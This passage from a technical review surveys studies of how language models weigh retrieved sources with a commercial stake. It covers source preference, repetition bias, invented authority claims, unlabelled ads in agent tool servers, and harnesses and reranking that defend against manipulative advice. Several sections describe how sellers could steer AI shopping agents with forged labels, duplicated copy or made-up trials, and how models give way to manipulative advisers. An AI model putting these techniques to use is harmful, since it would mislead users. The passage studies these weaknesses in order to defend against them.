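A retrieval-augmented model faces a harder task than any in these experiments. The stories stated the payment outright, and even in the YouTube experiment the prompt introduced the text as a "sponsor message". On the web, the stake is often undisclosed or missing from the retrieved passage. The model has to work out that a stake exists, and which claims it affects, before it can discount anything, while the experiments mostly test the discounting.

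Retrieved text is also longer. Even the longest transcripts were single sponsored segments, whereas a search can return passages from many pages, each by a different author with a different stake. The user also asks which purifier to buy, rather than how good a product seems given one person's recommendation.

A developer therefore shouldn't take good results on short stories as evidence that a model will discount a vendor's page. The stories do suggest a way to present a stake record's contents to the model. If the system writes "the maker of A paid for this review" directly beside a short passage, the task looks more like the one on which GPT-4o reached 0.911. Wu and colleagues also found that the larger models and the reasoning models usually handled differences in payment more consistently than differences between speakers. That is mildly encouraging, because payments, unlike character,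 leave records. But none of the three experiments put such a label on a search result, so it is still a guess that the label would help there.

### Newer models and related tests

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments directly on 2026 models, and the original results are too mixed to predict confidently how those models would do. Larger models did better than small ones, which suggests that current models should have improved, but reasoning models did worse than the best non-reasoning ones, and most leading models now reason before they answer.

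The only reuse of the three-part design does not help on this point. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied it to language teaching, with tutors in place of salespeople, but still used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report a correlation of 0.958 with human judgements when the prompt describes the teacher's possible motives. That number deserves little weight because the paper contains broken citation commands and stray passages about fraud detection and graph theory.

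Newer models have been tested on related abilities. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models could tell harmful advice from helpful advice when asked to rate it, yet often followed the harmful advice anyway. The adviser in their tests had a hidden aim rather than a stated commercial stake. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether models change their beliefs more for reliable websites than for unreliable ones, and separates a site's reliability from its popularity. Reliability is closer to reputation than to a stake, since a reliable site can still have something to sell.

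*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven models respond to pressure from simulated users. The users challenged both wrong and right answers by insisting, claiming expertise or citing a source that the model couldn't look up. The team's scoring method would also suit a test of commercial motives, which this study did not include.

A model that gives way less often is not necessarily better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Basta and colleagues therefore calculate two numbers from the share of correct challenges the model accepts (H) and the share of incorrect challenges it accepts (F):

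d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The value d′ measures how well the model separates correct challenges from incorrect ones, and c measures its overall tendency to reject challenges.

Suppose one model accepts 80% of correct challenges and 20% of incorrect ones, so that d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. A second model accepts 30% of correct challenges and 2% of incorrect ones, so that d′ is 1.53 and c is 1.29. The second model accepts incorrect challenges a tenth as often, but it is much less likely to accept any challenge (higher c) and slightly worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones (lower d′). Similarly, a model could reject more of vendors' false claims only because it had begun to reject nearly everything.

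Only the two GPT-6 models in the study, Luna and Luna Pro, discriminated well. Citations that the models couldn't check made five of the seven more likely to give way and four of them worse at discriminating. The team also told the models to change an answer only when a fresh check or checkable evidence supported the change. This instruction mostly changed how readily the models gave way, and improved discrimination in only one.

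That result is a reason for caution about the sentence on intentions and incentives. The sentence must have done more than lower every rating by the same amount, because that would not have raised the correlations. But nobody can tell whether it helped the models separate sound recommendations from poor ones without knowing which of the 300 products were good.

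## Checking what else sways a model: names, repetition and confident wording

A model may rank a laboratory's report above a maker's advertisement because the maker gains from the claim, because the model has a general bias towards laboratories, or because the laboratory's result appears in three of the retrieved passages. The answer looks the same in each case, but only a model that takes the maker's stake into account would treat the filter dimensions the maker gives differently from its advertising claim. Developers therefore have to measure how much names, repetition and wording affect a model's answers before concluding that it is vigilant about motives.

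### The same fact under different names

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured *source preference*, a model's tendency to favour information or items from certain sources when the content is equally good. They used invented people, buildings and products so that no model could settle a conflict from memory. Each of their 7,440 conflicts consists of two tables that differ in one detail. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model has to pick a date.

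The team first recorded the probability that the model gave to table A's answer when neither table had a source. Then it attributed each table to an invented source, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" or a social media user with a random name, and recorded the probability again. The source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

For example, if naming the sources raises the probability of the 1986 date from 0.50 to 0.62, the preference for that date's source is 12 percentage points. The team showed every pair in both orders because many models favour a table for being first or second.

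All 13 open-weight models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Overall, they favored government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both private persons and social media users. The models also gave more weight to sources with higher circulation or more followers. That effect vanished when the team presented the circulation number as an article ID, so the models were not just reacting to a large number.

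This order is sensible for a date of birth, because a civil registry keeps the records. But none of the invented sources gained anything from either date, so the experiment tests how models respond to reputation or competence more than whether they watch for motives. For commercial text, the main concern is that if a newspaper reprints the press release for purifier A, the maker's claim may gain weight from the newspaper's name although nobody has checked it.

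Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for this measurement. Schuster and colleagues also asked the same models directly about credibility. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source contrast, the model stated a stronger preference than it had shown in its choices, and in 38 it stated the opposite preference.

With real names, the models' preferences depend on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached the names of news outlets, journals and shops to content with the same meaning and had 12 models choose. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. They chose Best Buy in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The models seem to consider a source's expertise in the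 subject. A shop's expertise and stake grow together, though, since Best Buy has the most expertise in the goods it has the most interest in selling.

Names are also easy to imitate. Khan and colleagues found that models recognised an outlet's web address or social media handle mainly when it resembled the outlet's name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it appeared under its full name and 53% when it appeared under the handle @apfactcheck. The team warns that impostors could exploit this. A seller might give its review site an address that resembles a consumer group's.

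Researchers gave the models articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their skew towards left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it.

### Repetition outweighs the source

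Schuster and colleagues next set a government source against social media users. They gave the users' answer more support in three ways and measured how far each shifted the models' preference towards the users.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |
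| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 |

Adding a second copy of the table, in either arrangement, made all the models prefer the social media answer. When two users shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's answer.

Repeating one user's table moved the models about five times as far as adding a second user, though only the second user might be another witness. This is *repetition bias*, a tendency to believe what appears more often in the input even when the repeats add no evidence. It can outweigh a source preference. The small model Gemma-3-4B favoured the government over social media users by 3.4 points, but repetition shifted it by 33.2 points.

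The team then added a prompt instruction to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer, with a warning that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the bias but in most cases did not restore the original order of sources, though it did for the largest Llama model. Fine-tuning combined with a similar prompt worked better on Gemma-3-4B, the only model the team trained.

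These figures come from an artificial setting in which the copies were identical and the models had to pick an answer without reasoning first. A search system that removes exact duplicates would have prevented the problem. Commercial copies are harder to remove because websites change the headline, cut a paragraph or add their own opening to a press release. A maker can also easily try to exploit repetition by supplying its product description to ten resellers. Schuster and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

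### Favoured websites in live search

Source preference is harder to measure in search agents because the items they choose among really differ. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Each search returned up to ten live results, each with a title, excerpt and web address, and the agent selected those it would show the user.

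A site may win often because its items are better or appear higher on the page. To rule out these explanations, the team had another model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the site's name or address. The team then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. It also showed every list in all its rotations, so that each result appeared once in every position.

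The team used these comparisons to calculate a score for each site. A score of +10 means an agent would select the site's items 10 percentage points more often than an average site's. All 12 models favoured Walmart, which scored between +11 and +25. Ten models favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service.

Song and colleagues tested pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of request) when that item came from a site it favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided. It chose the worse item 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

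The 68% probably overstates the harm to users. The sites that most models avoided for products and hotels include Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. A Reddit thread can mention every feature on the user's list without offering a room to book, so an agent may be right to choose a Booking.com page instead. Consistent with this, most models chose the worse item more often when avoiding a disliked site than when drawn to a favourite.

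Two further experiments isolated the effect of the name. In the first, the team hid all addresses and site names in the saved results, then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. For nine of the 11 models in this test, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change. Removing a site's name from the text but leaving its address visible would therefore do little to reduce the effect.

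In the second experiment, the team took two matched items and swapped their addresses and site names. A product gained 19 to 65 points when it carried a favoured site's label instead of an avoided one's. The gain was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, though for three models the hotel gain could be due to chance. A seller could therefore gain by listing a purifier on a marketplace that agents favour, without changing the description.

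### Filling gaps with a reputation

Some of this preference comes from what an agent assumes when a fact is missing. Song and colleagues noticed agents selecting a product with no visible price, reasoning that the shop usually had low prices. To test this, they offered five models two matched products, one from a favoured shop and one from an avoided shop. They then tried three changes: adding the same acceptable price to both products, stating that the web address was unrelated to the price, and stating that the avoided shop was usually cheap.

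| Model | Favoured shop chosen | Same price added | Told address and price are unrelated | Told the other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price reduced the preference in every model, but the models still chose the favoured shop between 59% and 94% of the time, so the missing price explains only part of the preference. Telling the models that address and price are unrelated had almost no effect. Calling the other shop cheap worked better, but it replaces one assumption with another and may not be true.

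The buyers in Milgrom's model assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, but these agents did nearly the opposite for shops they favoured. Their optimism is partly excusable because they saw only excerpts. But it could let a well-known purifier brand leave out its smoke score and lose less than an unknown brand would.

### Relevance, references and invented trials

An early study suggested that signs of credibility barely affect which text a model agrees with. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one real web paragraph for each side. A paragraph's *win rate* was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding a line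 at the top to identify the question the text was about raised it substantially.

This finding suggests that self-promotional lists have an advantage, because their titles resemble questions. However, the models tested were of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation and saw no web addresses. The experiment also didn't test whether a source's stake in a claim affected the models, although the material included sources with a stake. In the team's aspartame example, the paragraph arguing against a link to cancer quotes the secretary general of the International Sweeteners Association.

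More recent models do respond to signs of evidence, including false ones. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend a skincare product from a list of ten. One was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine were from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

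Even a slight preference can decide every trial when products are otherwise tied, so that result need not reflect a strong brand preference. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. In a larger experiment that varied the products' quality, brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while price, rating and number of reviews explained 82.4%.

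The researchers then restored the tie and added marketing language to one invented brand. An invented brand without this language won about 4% of the time.

| Language added to the invented brand | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof, such as testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
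| Anchoring, such as a high "usual" price | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Fear of missing out | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

The models largely resisted open sales pressure but accepted clinical evidence that Chu and Hou had made up. Bolder claims of authority raised the invented brand's share to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 100% with Gemini, but lowered it to 8.8% with Claude. Claude may have treated the bolder claims as implausible, though three levels of boldness are too few to establish a pattern.

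It's reasonable for a model to give some weight to a seller's claim of a trial, since some sellers who have none will be afraid to invent one. But a choice between otherwise identical products can't show whether the model gives the claim too much weight. It helps to compare the effect of the language with that of a higher rating or a lower price. Chu and Hou estimate that authority language has the same effect as an extra 0.17 rating stars or a 15.3% price cut.

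*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) makes the same conversion for AI shopping agents. A claim of authority was worth about 20% of the price and the strongest social proof about 21%, but weak and moderate social proof were worth only around 1%. Scarcity was worth 1.6%, even though the agent chose the scarce product when prices were equal. If similar results hold for purifiers, an agent would rate a $200 model about level with an identical $240 model that carries an unchecked endorsement, which the seller can write for free.

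Competition also pushes sellers towards such language. When one invented brand used it, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine did, the real brand recovered to 93.8% because the effects largely cancelled out. But in 1,414 tests where only some invented brands used it, the plainly described ones never won, so a small company that refuses to invent a trial would lose to one that does.

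Chu and Hou also built a small retrieval system to see where the language takes effect. The language hardly changed which products the system retrieved, and almost all of its effect came when the model chose among them. In this test at least, a filter at the search stage would have missed the problem.

An unsupported label can make a model trust a claim. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a note beginning "According to the verified source" made seven of eight models abandon 45% to 88% of the trivia answers they had got right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. That is the right response to a true record, but a seller can falsely claim to be "verified" or "correct 95% of the time". A system that labels sources should therefore keep its labels separate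 from the page text, where a seller could forge them.

The weight a model gives to a job title can also depend on how the claim is worded. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how people and models rated vague New Age statements from a scientist and a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible, while models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of 12 combinations of model and question format. Rewriting the statements in the vocabulary of physics shifted the models back towards the scientist, though the statements were still just as empty. The models seem to have rated the statements by whether the wording suited the speaker. A purifier maker that writes like an engineer would pass that test even if its figures were false.

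### Why a taste for institutions is not a discount

A source preference weights a claim by who makes it, whereas a discount for stake depends on whether the source stands to gain from that particular claim. The two often agree. For example, a model that prefers public bodies to anonymous accounts will also give less weight to a reseller posting under a false name. They disagree when a ministry praises its own programme of purifiers for schools, because the model gives the claim more weight for the ministry's name when it should give it less for the ministry's stake. They also disagree when the maker of A admits that A is too weak for large rooms. A model that simply distrusts manufacturers would dismiss this admission, which is especially informative because it goes against the maker's interest.

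Favoring famous brands is an even worse way to judge commercial text. The maker of a famous purifier gains from calling it "best on the market" just as an unknown maker does. The famous maker may have more reputation to lose if customers catch it lying, but "best" is too vague for them to prove false.

Song and colleagues' hotel results suggest that the agents' preferences have little to do with a source's stake in the claim. Marriott, Hilton and IHG gain directly when someone books one of their rooms, yet most of the models showed no clear preference for or against the chains' own sites. Most of them avoided Reddit, where far fewer of the people posting gain from a booking. There may have been good reasons for this, such as the need for a page that takes bookings, but a discount for stake would have shifted preference toward Reddit and away from the chains' sites.

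To detect whether a model discounts for stake, a developer has to keep the name, wording and number of copies the same while changing only the payer, for example from a consumer group to the maker of product A. Then the payer should stay the same while the claim changes from "A removes the most smoke" to "the filter measures 40 by 30 cm". A model that discounts for stake will trust the first claim less when the maker pays and the second almost as much as before, whereas a model that distrusts companies in general will trust both less.

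## Adjusting the weights without retraining

If a model relies too heavily on sellers' claims, a developer can try to correct this without retraining it. The simplest method is to add a sentence to the model's instructions. More complex methods select which passages the model receives, change how it processes them, or override its choice afterwards. Most of these complex methods use a score for each source, which usually measures the source's reputation rather than its stake in the claim.

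### Instructions to consider motives

An instruction takes almost no effort to add, and it often helps a little. Wu and colleagues made models' judgements of sponsorships more consistent by adding a sentence about intentions and incentives. Schuster and colleagues tried a warning about repetition, which weakened the repetition bias but usually did not remove it.

Robinson and colleagues measured both the benefits and the harms of a warning. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best second-hand deal while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four code changes to accept. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and argued for or against it. The models succeeded in 71.2% of tasks without an adviser, 91.1% with a helpful one and 30.6% with a harmful one, so harmful advice lowered their success rate by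 40.6 percentage points.

The models were warned that the advice "can either be helpful or manipulative" and told to follow it only if they believed it was correct. This recovered 18.1 of the lost points, but it lowered scores by 15.6 points when the advice was good. On the code task, it recovered only 0.8 points. The models became more reluctant to take any advice and only somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

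These advisers were designed to always give wrong advice. But a purifier maker who says "buy A" is right whenever A is the best choice, so the same reluctance could do more harm with commercial sources.

Instructions also fail to remove influences that a model doesn't seem to control. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three shopping agents choose among eight products in a mock online shop. With everything else equal, a product's odds of being chosen were 1.4 to 3.4 times as high in the top row as in the bottom row, depending on the model. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference, although telling it to care about price made it more sensitive to price.

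### Stake labels

A label gives the model a fact to reason with, which a general warning does not. Suppose a search returns a passage from Clean Air Guide, the imaginary review site that the maker of purifier A secretly owns. Without a label, the model sees this:

```
Source: Clean Air Guide
Title:  Best air purifiers for smoke
Text:   Purifier A removes more smoke than any other model.
        Its filter measures 40 by 30 cm. In small rooms,
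        rival B is the better choice.
```

With a stake label, it sees this:

```
Source: Clean Air Guide
Title:  Best air purifiers for smoke
Stake:  The maker of A owns this site (company register).
        "A removes more smoke": owner gains if believed.
        "Filter measures 40 by 30 cm": no stake found.
        "B is better in small rooms": owner loses slightly.
Text:   Purifier A removes more smoke than any other model.
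        Its filter measures 40 by 30 cm. In small rooms,
        rival B is the better choice.
```

This method fits the definition of a stake more closely than any other that leaves the model unchanged, because it treats the three claims separately and keeps them all visible. It adds a few dozen words per passage, but most of the work is in building the record it relies on.

A short label is a much cruder signal. Allouah and colleagues randomly tagged products "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", and found that the first tag made agents less likely to choose a product and the second made them more likely to. A "Sponsored" tag shows that a seller paid for placement, which is no reason to doubt the price or customer rating beside it. "Overall Pick" is the platform's own endorsement, and the platform may have a stake in which product sells. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial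 Intervention* (2026) concludes from these results that agents may discount ordinary advertising labels while giving more weight to signals that look organic or authoritative. If so, sellers would benefit more from buying endorsements than advertisements.

Labels written by sellers also leave most advertising unmarked. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for paid content in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents call outside tools such as a shop's search. They found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers. But of the 6,499 ads they collected, just 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, 30.0% named the advertiser, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they checked for. Penalising only labelled ads would therefore favour sellers who leave the label off.

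Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard annotation for each ad, with fields for a sponsored flag, the advertiser, the reason for selecting the ad, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's software could display these fields regardless of the model's answer. A stake label needs both the payer's identity and the claims the payment affects, but the proposal covers only the first. The server's operator fills in the fields, so a dishonest operator can leave them blank. Software could catch some omissions by checking the links for commission codes, but 64.9% of the ad links hid their destination.

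Developers have to judge a label by its effect on the model's answers, because the model's stated opinion of a source may change when its behaviour does not. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes a test in which models judged identical text labelled as their own or as another assistant's. They rated text labelled as their own about 0.10 points higher for reliability on a seven-point scale, but they corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Because both scores were perfect, the test may have missed a difference that harder errors would have revealed.

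### Reranking

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reorder search results by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability of the source type

The hand-set reliability values are 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

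The test collection had 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims. Over ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%. The misleading share dropped on four questions, stayed the same on four and doubled on two, even though every misleading document carried one of the low-reliability labels. With so few questions, the small average improvement could easily be due to chance. The researchers also note that anyone who faked a respectable label would escape the penalty.

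These numbers measure reputation, not stake. A trial paid for by the maker of A gets 0.95, the same as an independent one. A manufacturer's own page has no category, and if the system files it under "unknown", the weight of 0.35 applies even to its harmless facts. Suppose a user asks for the size of A's filter. The maker's page gives the size and has a similarity of 0.90, while a newspaper article about smoke mentions A in passing and has a similarity of 0.50. The maker's page scores 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.32 and the article scores 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.38, so the article ranks first even though it doesn't give the size. A multiplier for stake would have to change with the question, staying near 1 for dimensions and falling sharply for "which purifier is best?"

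Even choosing reputation scores is contentious. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares how models treat news outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and describes those ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

Developers who rely on passage order also have to retest after each model update. Allouah and colleagues found that the agent's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release.

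### Exclusion and approved lists

The simplest way to stop an interested source from influencing an answer is to exclude it from retrieval. Einarsson and colleagues' Icelandic study from July 2026 shows the drawbacks. Their service answered the same 287 questions both from web search and from a closed collection of about 670 articles that experts had written for it, mostly between 2011 and 2013.

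Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the closed-collection answers. Of the 179 questions they reviewed in both versions, only the web answer addressed the question in 82 cases, and only the closed-collection answer did in eight. Of the closed-collection answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the material was insufficient.

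When the closed collection did cover a question, its answers were better. Reviewers considered 87% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers that addressed the question. Reviewers objected to a source in 6% of all closed-collection answers and 35% of web answers, but these figures are not comparable because Einarsson and colleagues let them object to the vetted articles only for being out of date.

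An approved list of websites is a compromise between a closed collection and the open web. It has to be set in the search software, because when the same list was put in the prompt, about four in five citations were to websites not on it. Even a good list needs checking, since reviewers objected to 10% of the citations to the most-cited website in the study, a fact-checking project that the developers trusted.

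The wider set-up can affect which sources a system cites more than the list does. The deployed system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In a separate test with the same questions and search tool, the same model cited RÚV 50 times whether or not it had the list. The main known differences between the test and the deployed system were the format in which the model returned its citations and a gap of a few days.

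An approved list records someone's view of which publishers are respectable, so it doesn't show whether a publisher has a stake in a claim either. It would usually let in a ministry's praise of its own programme and keep out the maker's filter dimensions. Einarsson and colleagues add that a list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body. They suggest letting web search draw on the service's own vetted articles as well as the rest of the web. Users could also choose which kinds of source a search may use.

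### Changing the model's attention

Exclusion is all or nothing, so researchers have looked for ways to keep a passage but reduce its influence inside the model. The best-known early method is *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A language model processes each word using weighted information from the words before it, in many parallel units called attention heads. CrAM reduces these weights for passages with low credibility scores.

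It first looks for the heads that matter. For 100 practice questions, the researchers added a false passage to the input and measured how much less likely the model became to give the false answer when a particular head ignored that passage. They kept the heads with the largest effect. When the system answers a real question, it converts each passage's credibility score *s* into a multiplier:

multiplier = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

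The chosen heads multiply their attention to the passage by this number and rescale the weights so that they again add up to one.

Deng and colleagues compared CrAM with two simpler ways of using the same scores, which GPT-3.5 assigned. The table gives the percentage of trivia questions each model answered exactly right.

| Model | Four sound passages | One false passage added | Scores shown in the prompt | Low-scoring passages excluded | CrAM |
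|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 62.5 | 28.0 | 20.5 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3-8B | 64.3 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

Exclusion achieved most of the gain, and CrAM added 1.8 to 4.5 points. Showing the scores in the prompt helped Llama 3 considerably but made Llama 2 worse. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones probably use such scores better. The test was also easy for exclusion because GPT-3.5 had written each false passage to support a wrong answer, so removing those passages lost little of value.

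The formula is awkward for anyone who wants a moderate discount because it always gives the lowest-scoring passage a multiplier of zero, however good that passage is. If three passages score 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, their multipliers are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the chosen heads give the first passage no weight.

CrAM scores a document by the probability that it contains no misinformation, which is close to the source's reputation but different from its stake in the claim. In principle the method could account for stake, because it applies the multiplier word by word, so a developer could give the boast a lower multiplier than the filter dimensions. Deng and colleagues did not try this. It would also require access to the model's internal workings, which companies that offer their models only as an online service don't normally provide.

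### Scoring sources when passages conflict

Several systems from 2026 intervene when retrieved passages disagree. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the passages in pairs with a small classifier and sends uncertain pairs to a language model. It then sorts each conflict into one of three types. If the passages come from different periods, it prefers the newer one. If they express different opinions, it presents them all with attribution. If they contradict each other on a fact, it scores the sources on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other passages.

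On one set of conflicting passages, ConflictRAG answered 68.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.1% for a single detailed prompt to find and resolve the conflicts, and 49.2% for ordinary retrieval. Detecting conflicts cost about 2.6 US cents per question. On 200 factual conflicts, ConflictRAG's scoring picked the source that human judges preferred 82.7% of the time. Asking a language model to choose did nearly as well, at 78.3%.

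None of the five criteria measures whether a source has a stake in the claim. Authority, which had the largest weight, is mostly reputation, and a maker's page full of recent, exact figures would score well on recency and specificity. Consistency favours whatever most passages repeat, a weakness shared by methods that estimate reliability from agreement. The opinion rule is also risky with commercial text, because a system that classified "A is the best purifier" as opinion would present the maker's and an independent tester's views as equal. But ConflictRAG would be a convenient place to record each source's stake, since it already identifies the disputed claim.

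In *EVIDENTIALRAG*, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) measure how strongly each passage supports each possible answer. They convert disagreement between passages into an uncertainty estimate, and depending on that estimate, the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer. On ambiguous questions from a standard test set, 34.8% of its answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method.

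Suppose a system uses their formulas but ignores stake. The maker's page says that A removes the most smoke, a laboratory says that B does, and each passage receives 8 units of evidence for its own answer. With two possible answers, the system assigns each passage a belief of 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 in its answer and leaves 0.2 undecided. The conflict between the two beliefs has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the system treats all of that as uncertainty, it ends up with 0.16 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.68 undecided. The maker's claim has cancelled the laboratory's result, although it would hardly have changed the mind of a reader who considered the maker's stake. A seller who cannot win the comparison could use this to keep the system from naming a winner.

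Dual-confidence contrastive decoding adjusts a model's predictions as it writes. Before answering, the model judges whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. At every word, the method then steers towards the predictions based on the most promising document and away from those based on the least promising one. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the method achieved the best result in 28 of 30 comparisons.

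The method scores how well a document seems to answer the question, so it doesn't measure the source's reputation or its stake in the claim. A self-promotional list titled "Best air purifiers for smoke" would probably score very well. Li and colleagues' test material is also easier than the web, because its false documents contain hedges such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard", which advertisers seldom use. The team notes that its test leaves out conflicts over a source's authority.

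### A harness that tracks trust

Robinson and colleagues went further than their warning and built a *harness*, software around the model that controls what the model sees and makes the final choice. When asked to rate advice from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (achieves it), the models gave harmful suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The harness makes the models use this ability to tell harmful advice from helpful advice, in four steps.

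1. One call to the model reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends, such as "buy listing C".
2. A second call, which never sees the adviser's arguments, estimates the value *v* of that action from −1 to 1.
3. The harness updates its trust in the adviser, *T*, a number from 0 to 1.
4. A third call, which sees neither the advice nor the estimate, chooses an action on its own. The harness then decides between the two actions.

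The third step uses Bayes' rule. The harness treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of such advice from a benevolent adviser and (1 − v)/2 as its probability from a malicious one. It works out the new probability *P* that the adviser is benevolent, then moves part of the way towards it:

new T = T + α × |v| × (P − T)

Suppose trust starts at 0.5, the recommended action has a value of −0.6, and the step size α is 0.5. The two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so P is 0.2. The new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41.

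In the fourth step, the harness compares the trust T with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds without help. If the two actions differ, the harness follows the advice only when T is larger than τ. For example, if τ is 0.7 and T is 0.41, it ignores the advice.

| Success rate across all tasks | Harmful advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the prompt | 48.7% | 75.6% |
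| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered 36.4 points under harmful advice, twice as much as the warning, but lost 17.2 points under good advice. The models reached 71.2% with no adviser, so good advice now added less than three points, which shows that the harness protected them mainly by making them ignore the adviser.

The arithmetic explains much of this. The shopping and code tasks involve one decision each. If trust starts at 0.5 every time, one piece of advice can move it no further than 0.25 or 0.75. With τ at 0.7, only advice with an estimated value above about 0.89 gets through. With τ at 0.8, no advice can, and with τ at 0.2, all of it does. The shopping results fit this closely:

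| Setting of τ, shopping task | Harmful advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 93.3% |
| The model's measured success rate | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| 0.8 | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Robinson and colleagues recommend setting τ to the measured rate. For shopping, though, a τ of 0.5 looks better unless harmful advice is much more common than good advice, because it scores 8 points lower under harmful advice but 22 points higher under good advice. The shopping figures are rough because they come from ten tasks, and in web navigation a τ of 0.5 did worse than the measured rate under both kinds of advice.

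The harness calls the model three times for each decision, and it used more output than the warning. It also depends on the value estimates. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the warning beat the harness when the advice was harmful.

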